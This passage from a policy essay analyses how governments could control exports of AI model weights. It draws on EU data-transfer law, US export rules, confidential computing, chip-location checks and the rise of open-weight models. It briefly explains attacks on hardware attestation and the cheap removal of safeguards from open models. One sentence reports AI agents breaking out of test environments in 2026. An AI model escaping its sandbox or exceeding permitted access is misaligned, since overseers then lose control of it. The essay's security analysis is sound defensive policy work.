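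The Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would settle part of this in favour of exporters. Information would not be personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person, and would not become personal data for that company merely because a later recipient could. A company that bought a model and could not extract anything from it could then send the weights to a foreign laboratory able to do so. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition in February 2026, and according to White's report that October, the member states wanted to keep the existing one. Until the member states and the European Parliament agree on a text, the existing definition and the court's reading of it remain the law.

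### Weights with no personal data in them

If regulators adopted the EDPB's view and treated weights that leak personal data as personal data, a developer that wanted to export freely would aim to produce weights that do not leak.

Licensing the training text would not keep personal data out of the weights. A publisher's permission settles the copyright, but newspapers and biographies contain information about living people, which the model can memorise just as well from a licensed copy. Synthetic text, which another model writes, could avoid this problem. If a developer trained only on synthetic problems in mathematics, programming and chemistry, with no names in them, the weights would contain no personal data under the EDPB's test. Chapter V would then not apply to them, even though the model might still be excellent at finding flaws in software.

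Developers can also change the training method. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that no single passage can influence the weights by more than a fixed amount. Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and found no detectable memorisation. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, so a frontier developer is unlikely to choose this method soon. Removing duplicate passages and filtering out names and addresses reduce performance much less, and might be enough to make extraction very unlikely.

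Each of these steps is good for privacy and makes the weights easier to export. The American rule likewise allows a company to sell a chatbot to China if the chatbot cannot reproduce the patient records it was trained on.

Using personal-data law to control weights would also restrict the wrong models. A hospital that trained a small model on its own patients' letters, to help doctors write new ones, might need a legal basis to send the weights to a clinic abroad, even though the model would pose little military risk. A far more dangerous model trained on synthetic text containing no personal data could be sent abroad without any GDPR formalities.

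## How each data-transfer tool would apply to model weights

Because personal-data law restricts the wrong models, a government that wants to keep dangerous ones at home would have to regulate the weights themselves. The United States no longer has general rules that do this. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's export control office (BIS) deleted entry 4E091, the classification for model weights, along with most of the January 2025 rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer can now send its best model to most countries without a licence, except to sanctioned states and certain military users.

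Anyone drafting a replacement could borrow from European data law, which offers country approvals, standard clauses, binding corporate rules, impact assessments and supplementary measures.

### A list of approved countries

An adequacy decision for weights would be a list of countries to which developers could send them freely, like the 18 favoured places in the 2025 rule. The European procedure would add a study of each country's law and practice, and a review at least every four years.

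The European Commission looks at how a state treats individuals. A licensing office would instead have to ask whether the country's own export law covers weights, so that a host there could not legally pass them to a buyer the first government had refused. It would also have to ask whether the country catches people who break that law. The US government has just deleted its own export-control entry for weights, so it is badly placed to ask other governments to adopt one.

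A list of countries also fits the EU poorly. The 2025 rule favoured Germany but not Poland, even though EU law lets companies send most goods with both civilian and military uses between member states without a licence. Country approval is also a poor guide to security, because the same German law applies to a guarded data centre and a rented rack in an office basement.

Approval can still give a government a reason to improve its laws, as when the US rewrote its surveillance rules to regain access to European data. The 2025 rule offered a similar incentive with chips. For countries outside the favoured group, according to a summary on LexBlog, it capped imports through 2027 at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a BIS measure of computing power, and could double the cap for governments that committed to protecting the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores 15,824,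 so the cap equalled about 50,000 of them. Access to weights would be a weaker incentive, because a country has less reason to change its laws to get the file if its companies can already query the model through hosted access.

### Licence terms for the host

Standard clauses would become licence terms that bind the foreign company running the model. The company would promise to keep the weights on named machines, share them with nobody, report government demands, let in an assessor, and delete its copy when the licence ends. Most of these terms already have a counterpart in the European clauses.

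Under EU rules, an exporter of personal data can suspend transfers if the recipient breaks its commitments, so the recipient gets no further records. This remedy does not carry over to model weights, because the host has the whole model after a single transfer. The developer can withhold the next version, which is a real threat while models improve this quickly, but it cannot take back the current one or confirm that the host has deleted it.

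The terms therefore have to provide their protection before the file leaves, so an official should read them first. This is feasible for frontier models because few companies make them and each would have a limited number of foreign hosts. It would be unmanageable for payroll records, where thousands of firms sign the clauses without official review.

Someone also has to be able to enforce the terms. The European clauses let people whose data is transferred sue the recipient. Model weights have no equivalent group of people, so the licensing government would need its own rights against the host, perhaps backed by a large deposit that the host forfeits if it breaks the terms.

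### Approval of a company's own sites

For weights, the equivalent of binding corporate rules is approval of a developer's own data centres. The 2025 rule had something close to this for chips. According to the law firm King & Spalding, its "universal" and "national" authorisations let approved companies build data centres abroad, subject to quotas and strict security standards. China's draft also favours a company's own sites. Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad would get automatic licences, according to the ministry's text, carried by 央视新闻 (CCTV News).

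This tool suits weights better than it suits personal data, because an inspector could visit every site that holds a frontier model. But the developer may not own those sites. Anthropic, for example, rents computing power from Amazon, whose technicians do not work for Anthropic. An approval that covered only the developer's corporate group would leave out the people who can open the servers, so the cloud company would need approval too.

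Inspectors also need a standard to apply. The GDPR requires security "appropriate to the risk", which is open to interpretation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, offers a more exact scale. It describes 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also sorts attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states running their highest-priority operations, and defines a matching security level for each.

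Later work has focused on Level 5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a standard for that level, with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data centre operators and chip suppliers. The standard's first version covers what a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

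With such a scale, a licence could name the level that a site must reach to hold a given model. But export law covers the copy in Frankfurt, not the one on the developer's servers in California. If a foreign intelligence service could break into the Californian servers, requiring Level 5 of the German host would not stop it from stealing the weights.

### Whether the host's government could take the weights

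A transfer impact assessment for model weights would examine whether authorities in the host country could obtain the file. Assessors could easily reuse the legal research done for personal data transfers. In Singapore, for instance, the Criminal Procedure Code lets authorised officers search computers during an investigation and demand the decryption keys. Countries that any exporter would consider safe have similar powers, so a test based only on whether such powers exist would rule out nearly every destination. The assessor therefore has to judge how the government would use them.

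The European approach, which lets an exporter rely on what the authorities do in practice, is too lenient for model weights. It is sensible for payroll records, since agencies make many demands and their habits become visible. But a government needs to seize a frontier model only once. TikTok could show that no Chinese authority had ever asked for its European data, but similar evidence from a model's host would be a poor guide to what the host's government might do in a war.

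Officials should also write the assessment themselves, because their country's intelligence agencies know more about the host's government than the exporter does. The developer would supply facts such as who holds the keys and who can enter the building. The assessment would have to cover theft as well as lawful demands, since a state with no legal route to the weights can still try to steal them.

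### Running a model on someone else's machine

The EDPB could not think of a technical measure that would protect data from a cloud provider that has to read it, and weights pose the same problem. On ordinary chips, the weights must be decrypted in the machine's memory before the model can run, because methods for calculating on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model.

Chipmakers now offer a partial solution called confidential computing, which Nvidia brought to AI chips with the H100 in 2023. It works roughly as follows:

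1. The developer puts the encrypted weights on the host's server and keeps the key.
2. The server's main processor and its AI chips set up a sealed area that the host's administrators and operating system cannot read.
3. The chips send the developer a signed statement of what they are and what software they are running. They sign it with keys that the manufacturers built in. Engineers call this step attestation.
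4. If the statement matches the software that the developer approved, the developer sends the decryption key into the sealed area.
5. The chips decrypt the weights there and run the model. After a restart the key is gone, and the machine has to ask again.

Confidential computing slows models only modestly. Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues tested language models on an Nvidia H100 chip in 2024 and measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries and almost none for the larger models. A 2-terabyte model needs dozens of these chips, so the links between them also need protection, which Nvidia added in its next generation, Blackwell.

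Confidential computing largely solves a problem that the EDPB could not, by keeping the host's staff and software from reading the data they process. A cloud company ordered to copy the weights could truthfully answer that it could not read them.

Confidential computing does much less against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, Jalen Chuang, Daniel Genkin and colleagues published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device built for under $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory. From the recordings, they recovered the keys Intel processors use to sign statements that a machine is protected. With a stolen key, they could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and they showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection. Intel and AMD say that physical attacks are outside the scope of what their products promise to stop.

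Many customers can accept that confidential computing is vulnerable to physical attacks, because those attacks are not their main worry. The weakness matters a great deal for model weights, since the person with physical access may be working for the host's government. Confidential computing still helps, because seizing the weights would take a laboratory attack on the hardware instead of a letter demanding them. The developer can refuse to send the decryption key to a machine that fails its checks, and it can make the key expire every day. A copy held on those terms is much more like hosted access than like a file the developer has given away.

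The developer still has to trust the chipmaker. European customers might hesitate because Nvidia, Intel and AMD are American companies subject to American orders. That is an advantage for a US government trying to protect American weights.

### Knowing where the chips are

Attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes smuggling as large enough to undermine US chip controls, so a developer could send a key to a genuine Nvidia chip that is no longer in the country it was sold to.

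The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with some mechanism for checking their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of the facility, statements from the company, or "pings". In a ping, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the greatest possible distance to the chip is:

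distance ≤ 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a Singapore server within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may only mean that the network is congested. The method cannot distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, just across the strait. It also fails if someone extracts the chip's signing key and answers from a different machine.

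People who follow the bill disagree about whether this would work at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that they could do it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated timing checks on H100 chips.

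*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, questions whether the checks would be reliable. It compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that had a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher found a serious flaw in that chip. The comparison seems strained, because answering a ping does not reveal what a chip is calculating. Still, any extra function in a chip's software gives attackers another target.

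Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott has backed a group of chip bills for the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senators have considered three chip bills for the package, including the Chip Security Act.

The Act would locate chips, but weights can run on chips that nobody tracks. It would also leave a smuggled chip working. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that supports the bill, quotes a provision under which the bill should not be read to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A developer that holds the decryption key has more control, because it can refuse the key to any chip that responds too slowly. The model then can't run on that chip, though the chip itself still works.

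### What would count as an export

All these tools depend on a trigger, the event that makes the rule apply. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic, China's draft and European data law define that event differently.

| Event | EU transfer rules, for personal data | China's draft, for restricted models | US directive of June 2026, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer abroad queries a hosted model | Transfer only if the answer discloses personal data | Not an export | Export |
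| The developer's foreign employee opens the protected file at the home office | Not a transfer | Probably not, since nothing leaves China | Export |
| A foreign company's technician views the protected file remotely | Transfer | Unclear; the test is whether technology moves abroad | Export |
| A foreign company installs a copy on its own server | Transfer | Export, licence needed | Export |

The European trigger, viewing the data, does not suit weights, because nobody can learn a model by reading 2 trillion numbers. A rule for weights should apply when a person could copy the file or take control of it, even if they never look at it. This would cover a foreign technician with administrator rights but not a customer who only asks the model questions. Harvard Law Review's essay draws roughly the same line under existing American law.

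The directive departed from BIS's earlier advice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which hold that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions are still on BIS's website. Before it lifted the order, the department also had to back away from using nationality as a trigger for the licence requirement. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence for Mythos 5, along with "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

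BIS chose a more practical trigger in its November 2026 rule on remote use of chips, which it presents as a way to stop companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre operator can usually find out where a customer that large has its headquarters, whereas Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship.

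### Frankfurt, Singapore and a foreign host

Suppose an American developer has the closed model from the earlier example, whose weights the 2025 rule would have controlled. It stores the weights in Frankfurt to serve European customers, then opens a Singapore office whose engineers work with the weights. Finally, it lets a cloud company headquartered in Singapore host the model there.

| Step | US law in December 2026 | The 2025 rule, if BIS had enforced it | A regime built from the data tools |
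|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in Frankfurt | No licence | No licence if the site met the security conditions | Germany on the approved list, and a site at the required security level |
| Singapore office | No licence for the weights; exclusion available for the developer's own advanced chips | No licence if the site met the security conditions | Approval of the developer's own sites |
| Singapore cloud company | No licence for the weights; licence for advanced chips shipped to the company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Licence terms, an official assessment of Singapore, and keys only for chips that pass attestation and location checks |

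The chip requirements in the Singapore rows are new. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. The rule exempts shipments to qualifying users with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. American law now controls the cloud company's chips more strictly than the model it would run on them.

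At each step, the GDPR applies to customers' conversations rather than to the weights. European customers' conversations can stay in Frankfurt, but if engineers in California read them to investigate a fault, that counts as a transfer, which the developer can cover by joining the Data Privacy Framework. Singapore has no adequacy decision, so if the Singapore office is a subsidiary and its engineers open those conversations, the developer needs standard clauses and an impact assessment, just as TikTok did for its engineers in China. If the Singapore cloud company also answers European customers, it needs the same paperwork. The developer would then have separate assessments of Singapore for the weights and for the conversations, and their conclusions might well be opposite.

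A letter like Anthropic's would affect all three steps. Until the developer obtained licences or exemptions, German customers would lose access, and so would every engineer in the Singapore office who was not an American citizen or permanent resident.

None of these regimes deals well with what the Singapore engineers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the security-level approach to methods and design knowledge, and lists 44 ways of attacking them. It notes that such knowledge cannot be isolated as one file because it also exists in documents, code and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Although the remote-viewing trigger suits weights poorly, it would work well for this knowledge.

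### Who would notice a breach

European regulators rarely discovered unlawful transfers themselves. They relied mostly on complaints from people who knew which company held their data. If a foreign host secretly copied a model's weights, the people the copy might harm would not know it existed.

An inspector would also struggle to detect stolen weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, with nothing like the gap in the rack that a smuggled chip leaves. The Chip Security Act lists periodic on-site audits among its possible mechanisms. Rehman (2026), a writer without legal training, sensibly points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that audits have to be random or at very short notice, since a company that knows the date can move things first. For weights, even a surprise audit would mainly check the locks, the staff lists and the number of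 machines.

Logs are more promising, especially for confidential computing, where every machine has to request a key from the developer. The key server therefore holds a record of each chip that ever ran the model. A regulator can inspect that server in California without entering a data center in Singapore. The record would show if a machine had suddenly stopped requesting keys, or if two machines had presented the same identity.

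Traffic records help too. A server that produces 5,000 tokens a second sends out about 20 kilobytes of text a second. At that rate, the illustrative 2-terabyte file would take just over three years to leave, so any faster outflow should set off an alarm. But the host controls the network equipment and could switch off the alarm to steal the weights, so the developer needs a measurement that the host cannot edit.

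Several governments have begun to rely on reports from companies. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. All three measures depend on a company noticing the problem and admitting it, though developers do have an incentive to find out who stole their weights.

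China has a scheme closer to the European complaint. Since 1 July 2026, any person or organisation may report thirteen kinds of violation of its strategic-mineral export controls to the Ministry of Commerce (Hamamoto, 2026, *China's Reporting Regime for Strategic-Mineral Export Control Violations*). The idea would also apply to model weights. The people most likely to see a model being copied are the host's own engineers, and a reward and a safe way to report might persuade one of them to come forward.

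## How weights get past a border rule: copying, publication, theft and rebuilding

A clerk who sends a file of customer records to the wrong country exposes only the people in that file. If European firms follow the transfer rules 99% of the time, the rules still protect most Europeans. But a single copy of a model's weights contains the whole model, and whoever holds it can make more copies, so one leak ends control over that model.

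Suppose a developer lets 50 foreign data centres hold its weights, and each has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

The percentages are invented, but they show why the number of copies matters so much. Although every site in the example is 99% reliable, the developer still has a 39% chance of losing the model. Halving the number of sites to 25 lowers that chance to 22%, as does halving the risk at every site.

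An article in Just Security points out that the holder of a leaked copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions, change it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. But running the model takes chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the illustrative 2-terabyte model needs 25 of them just to hold the weights, and serving millions of users would take thousands more. A shortage of chips would hinder a government that wanted to run its whole economy on a stolen model, but probably not a military hacking unit.

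A stolen model also loses value as better ones appear. Once anyone can download a stronger model, the stolen one gives the thief no advantage over other people. But it is as capable as before, and can still find software flaws that defenders have not fixed.

### Publication

The simplest way past an export rule is to publish the weights. American export regulations do not apply to most "published" technology and software, meaning material that anyone can get and pass on without restriction. Posting material on a public website counts as publishing it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, traces the open-weight exemption in entry 4E091 to this definition. The exclusion for published material existed before the entry and still applies now that the entry is gone. Commerce could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 because Anthropic had kept the weights private, but it probably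 could not have controlled a model whose weights were already on a public website.

Commerce can narrow the exclusion, as it did in 2020 when it kept control over computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can turn directly into a gun, even if someone posts them online. It could write a similar exception for the most capable weights, but the exception would bind only people and companies within reach of American law.

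A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but it gives up all of these options when it publishes the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further. CAISI, the US government's testing unit for AI, came to the same conclusion about the safeguards when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

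In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They estimate that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They also cite public reports about break-ins at several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

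The House report is mainly about ordinary business use. According to a blog's summary, Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them, a customer support assistant, handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or maintained a commercial agreement with one.

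American export law does not apply to this because the technology entered the country. China's draft controls exempt open-source releases that are already public. There was also no sale for customs or licensing officials to examine. The committees therefore turned to domestic measures, such as building American alternatives and finding out which models companies run.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models are worse, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, after which it is hard to trace. They are right about this, but the comparison is weak in another respect, because Alibaba cannot switch off or look into a copy of Qwen that Airbnb runs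 on American servers. The remaining worries are that the model may behave in ways that testers miss, and that companies may come to depend on later versions that Chinese developers could charge for or withhold.

### Theft

The best-documented leaks of weights involved models that their developers had shared with a limited group. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and Meta could not get all the copies removed. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

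Neither was a frontier model when it leaked, and a university laboratory is much easier to copy from than a guarded data centre. But both developers had chosen who could have the file, and Mistral's leak came from one of the people it had trusted. Standard clauses and licence terms rely on the same kind of trust.

The public cases of espionage involve secrets other than weights. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The secrets concerned Google's chips and the systems that run them. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology, though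 not from the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights, because a spy agency would have good reason to hide the theft and a developer might prefer not to announce it. In April 2024, the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cybersecurity agencies issued joint advice on securing AI systems, which included measures to protect weights.

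A licence requirement does little against theft because thieves don't apply for licences, though it can help indirectly by making the developer's customers guard their copies. Exporter liability also depends on a person or firm sending the file. In 2026, however, AI agents broke out of test environments, including the OpenAI models described in CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026).

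### Training on a rival's answers

A competitor can gain much of a model's ability through distillation, without touching the weights. American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of doing this on a growing scale:

- In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to an article in Just Security.
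- In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.
- In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models.
- In September 2026 three American agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's three.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the September warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies believe distillation greatly shortens development and lowers its cost, and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

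The accusers are competitors and governments in a trade dispute, and distillation is also a normal research method. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that American AI companies face lawsuits from writers and artists who say the companies illegally trained on their work. Still, the basic claim is probably right, because several companies and agencies reported similar behaviour over two years.

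It is harder to know how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies counted billions of tokens of extracted text. Even 50 billion tokens would be only about 0.6% of the 8 trillion in the illustrative training run, so a rival still needs its own web text and chips for the main run. Answers from American models are more useful in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason or use tools and a small amount of good material helps a lot.

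Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) instead attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. The two explanations overlap, because the agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to generate some of its synthetic data.

Controls on weights would not stop distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. American developers already block users in China, but the agencies say the Chinese companies got around the blocks through intermediaries.

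### How far behind the open models are

Companies abroad can also develop strong models largely through their own work, and people who learned the methods in one country can take them to another, as the founders of Manus did. If these companies publish their weights, controls on American models matter only while those models stay ahead.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured that lead for hacking skills in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on simulated company networks, where the model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their releases.

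*DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (Digital Watch) and *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (EconoTimes, 2026) report similar comparisons by CAISI.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Months behind the closed frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | Hacking skills | 6 to 10 | AISI |
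| DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | About 8 | Digital Watch |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Combined benchmarks | About 4 | EconoTimes |

The figures come from different tests, so the gap may not have halved in a year, but it has clearly narrowed on hacking. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited to Congress.

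AISI considers its long simulated attacks weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the sudden jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and its weights two weeks later. In Anthropic's test of building complete attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. In a harder test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Less than five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, anyone could download a model nearly as good at this kind of work.

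In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last, because American developers would get better at blocking distillation. GLM-5.3 is evidence against this so far, if Z.ai relied on distillation as heavily as the agencies allege.

The spread of open models also weakened the June directive. A Lawfare commentary describes the release of GLM-5.2, the day after the directive, as the market's response. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, though the release was well timed. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen a day later.

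Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that Commerce's reversal showed how hard it was to maintain such a restriction while comparable models were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but Cody also notes that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards, which gave Commerce a separate reason to lift the order.

### What controls can still do

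Supporters of controls can accept most of this and still argue that a delay of a few months is valuable. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. With Mythos Preview, defenders had a little over four months.

The United States enforced no general control on weights between May 2025 and June 2026, so the delay in those months came from the developers' money, chips and secrecy, not from export rules. A control on weights can keep theft from erasing that delay. A spy who copied the best closed model today would immediately get what open-weight developers might need four to eight months to match. Those months could matter a great deal to a state preparing an attack or to the software companies trying to stop it.

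Governments can also bind large companies. Airbnb answered the committees' questions and would presumably obey a law against using Qwen. According to another Lawfare commentary, the Trump administration was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Moonshot AI and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

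A hosting ban would address the chairmen's worry about dependence fairly well, but it would do little about an attacker like the one in South Korea, who does not need a cloud company's approval. The committees found that much of the use is hard to track even among law-abiding companies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban and instead proposes requiring developers of open models, like those of closed ones, to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. That could work for American developers and for foreign ones that want to sell in the United States.

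In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one because only a few companies make the advanced ones, and each is a physical object that can't be copied over a network. Anyone who trains or runs a large model needs them, however they got the weights.

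The evidence for chip controls is mixed. Chatham House accepts that they limit the computing power of Chinese companies, yet DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also found that Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints", according to The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Washington has also applied the controls inconsistently, approving exports of Nvidia's second most advanced chip to China in December 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from early December, expects American policy to settle somewhere between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

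Nobody knows how strong Chinese models would be without the chip controls, so a narrow gap with US models does not prove that the controls failed. An article in Just Security takes the reasonable middle position that controls can gain time and make the frontier harder to reach but can no longer decide who leads in AI.

Chip controls are also much better at limiting large-scale use than small-scale use. Training a frontier model or serving a whole country takes thousands of chips, which a government has some chance of tracking, but a single attack takes very little computing. AISI estimated that one long run of V4-Pro in its simulated networks cost $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices.

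## Why a weights rule could be struck down, withdrawn or ignored

A rule on model weights can fail even if nobody copies, steals or rebuilds the model. A court can strike it down, the government that wrote it can drop it, and other countries can decline to help enforce it.

### Who would sue

Schrems could challenge Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield because Facebook had sent data about him abroad, and he thought the rules protected it too little. Nobody has a comparable personal stake in a file of weights. A hospital might fear that hackers will use a leaked model against it, but American courts require a concrete injury, and such a fear would rarely be enough. The rule would more obviously injure those it restricts, such as a developer that cannot export its model, a customer who loses access or a researcher who wants to post weights online.

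No court has ruled on a weights control, so this is an inference from who would gain and lose. The Legion Legaltech suit over the June directive fits it, since the company complained that the government had restricted too much. If later cases follow the same pattern, successful suits will loosen or remove weights rules, whereas Schrems's victories led to stricter frameworks for data transfers.

American plaintiffs might not have to apply for a licence before suing. Under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, a person can challenge a licensing scheme without applying under it if it gives officials wide discretion over speech. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this principle to export licences for encryption software. The judges added that a rule limited to exports still restricts the speaker, who has a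 right to address foreigners too.

Chinese developers have no similar route, because Chinese courts cannot strike down a regulation as unconstitutional.

### Whether weights are speech

The free-speech case against an American weights licence has four premises:

1. Sharing model weights is a form of speech.
2. A rule that makes people get official permission before they speak is a "prior restraint", which American courts distrust more than punishment afterwards.
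3. Such a licensing scheme is lawful only if it limits officials' discretion and gives applicants quick access to a court.
4. Export licensing does neither.

The argument comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that filled fewer than four printed pages. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for the code, his instructions in English and the academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and the officials later dropped their claim about the paper.

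In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and that colleagues can compile the code to test the idea. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer. The majority replied that expression is still protected when it is mixed with a practical function.

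The judges then compared the export rules with the safeguards the Supreme Court requires of licensing schemes for speech. The last column below is an inference about what would satisfy a court today.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in 1999 | What a weights licence would need |
|---|---|---|
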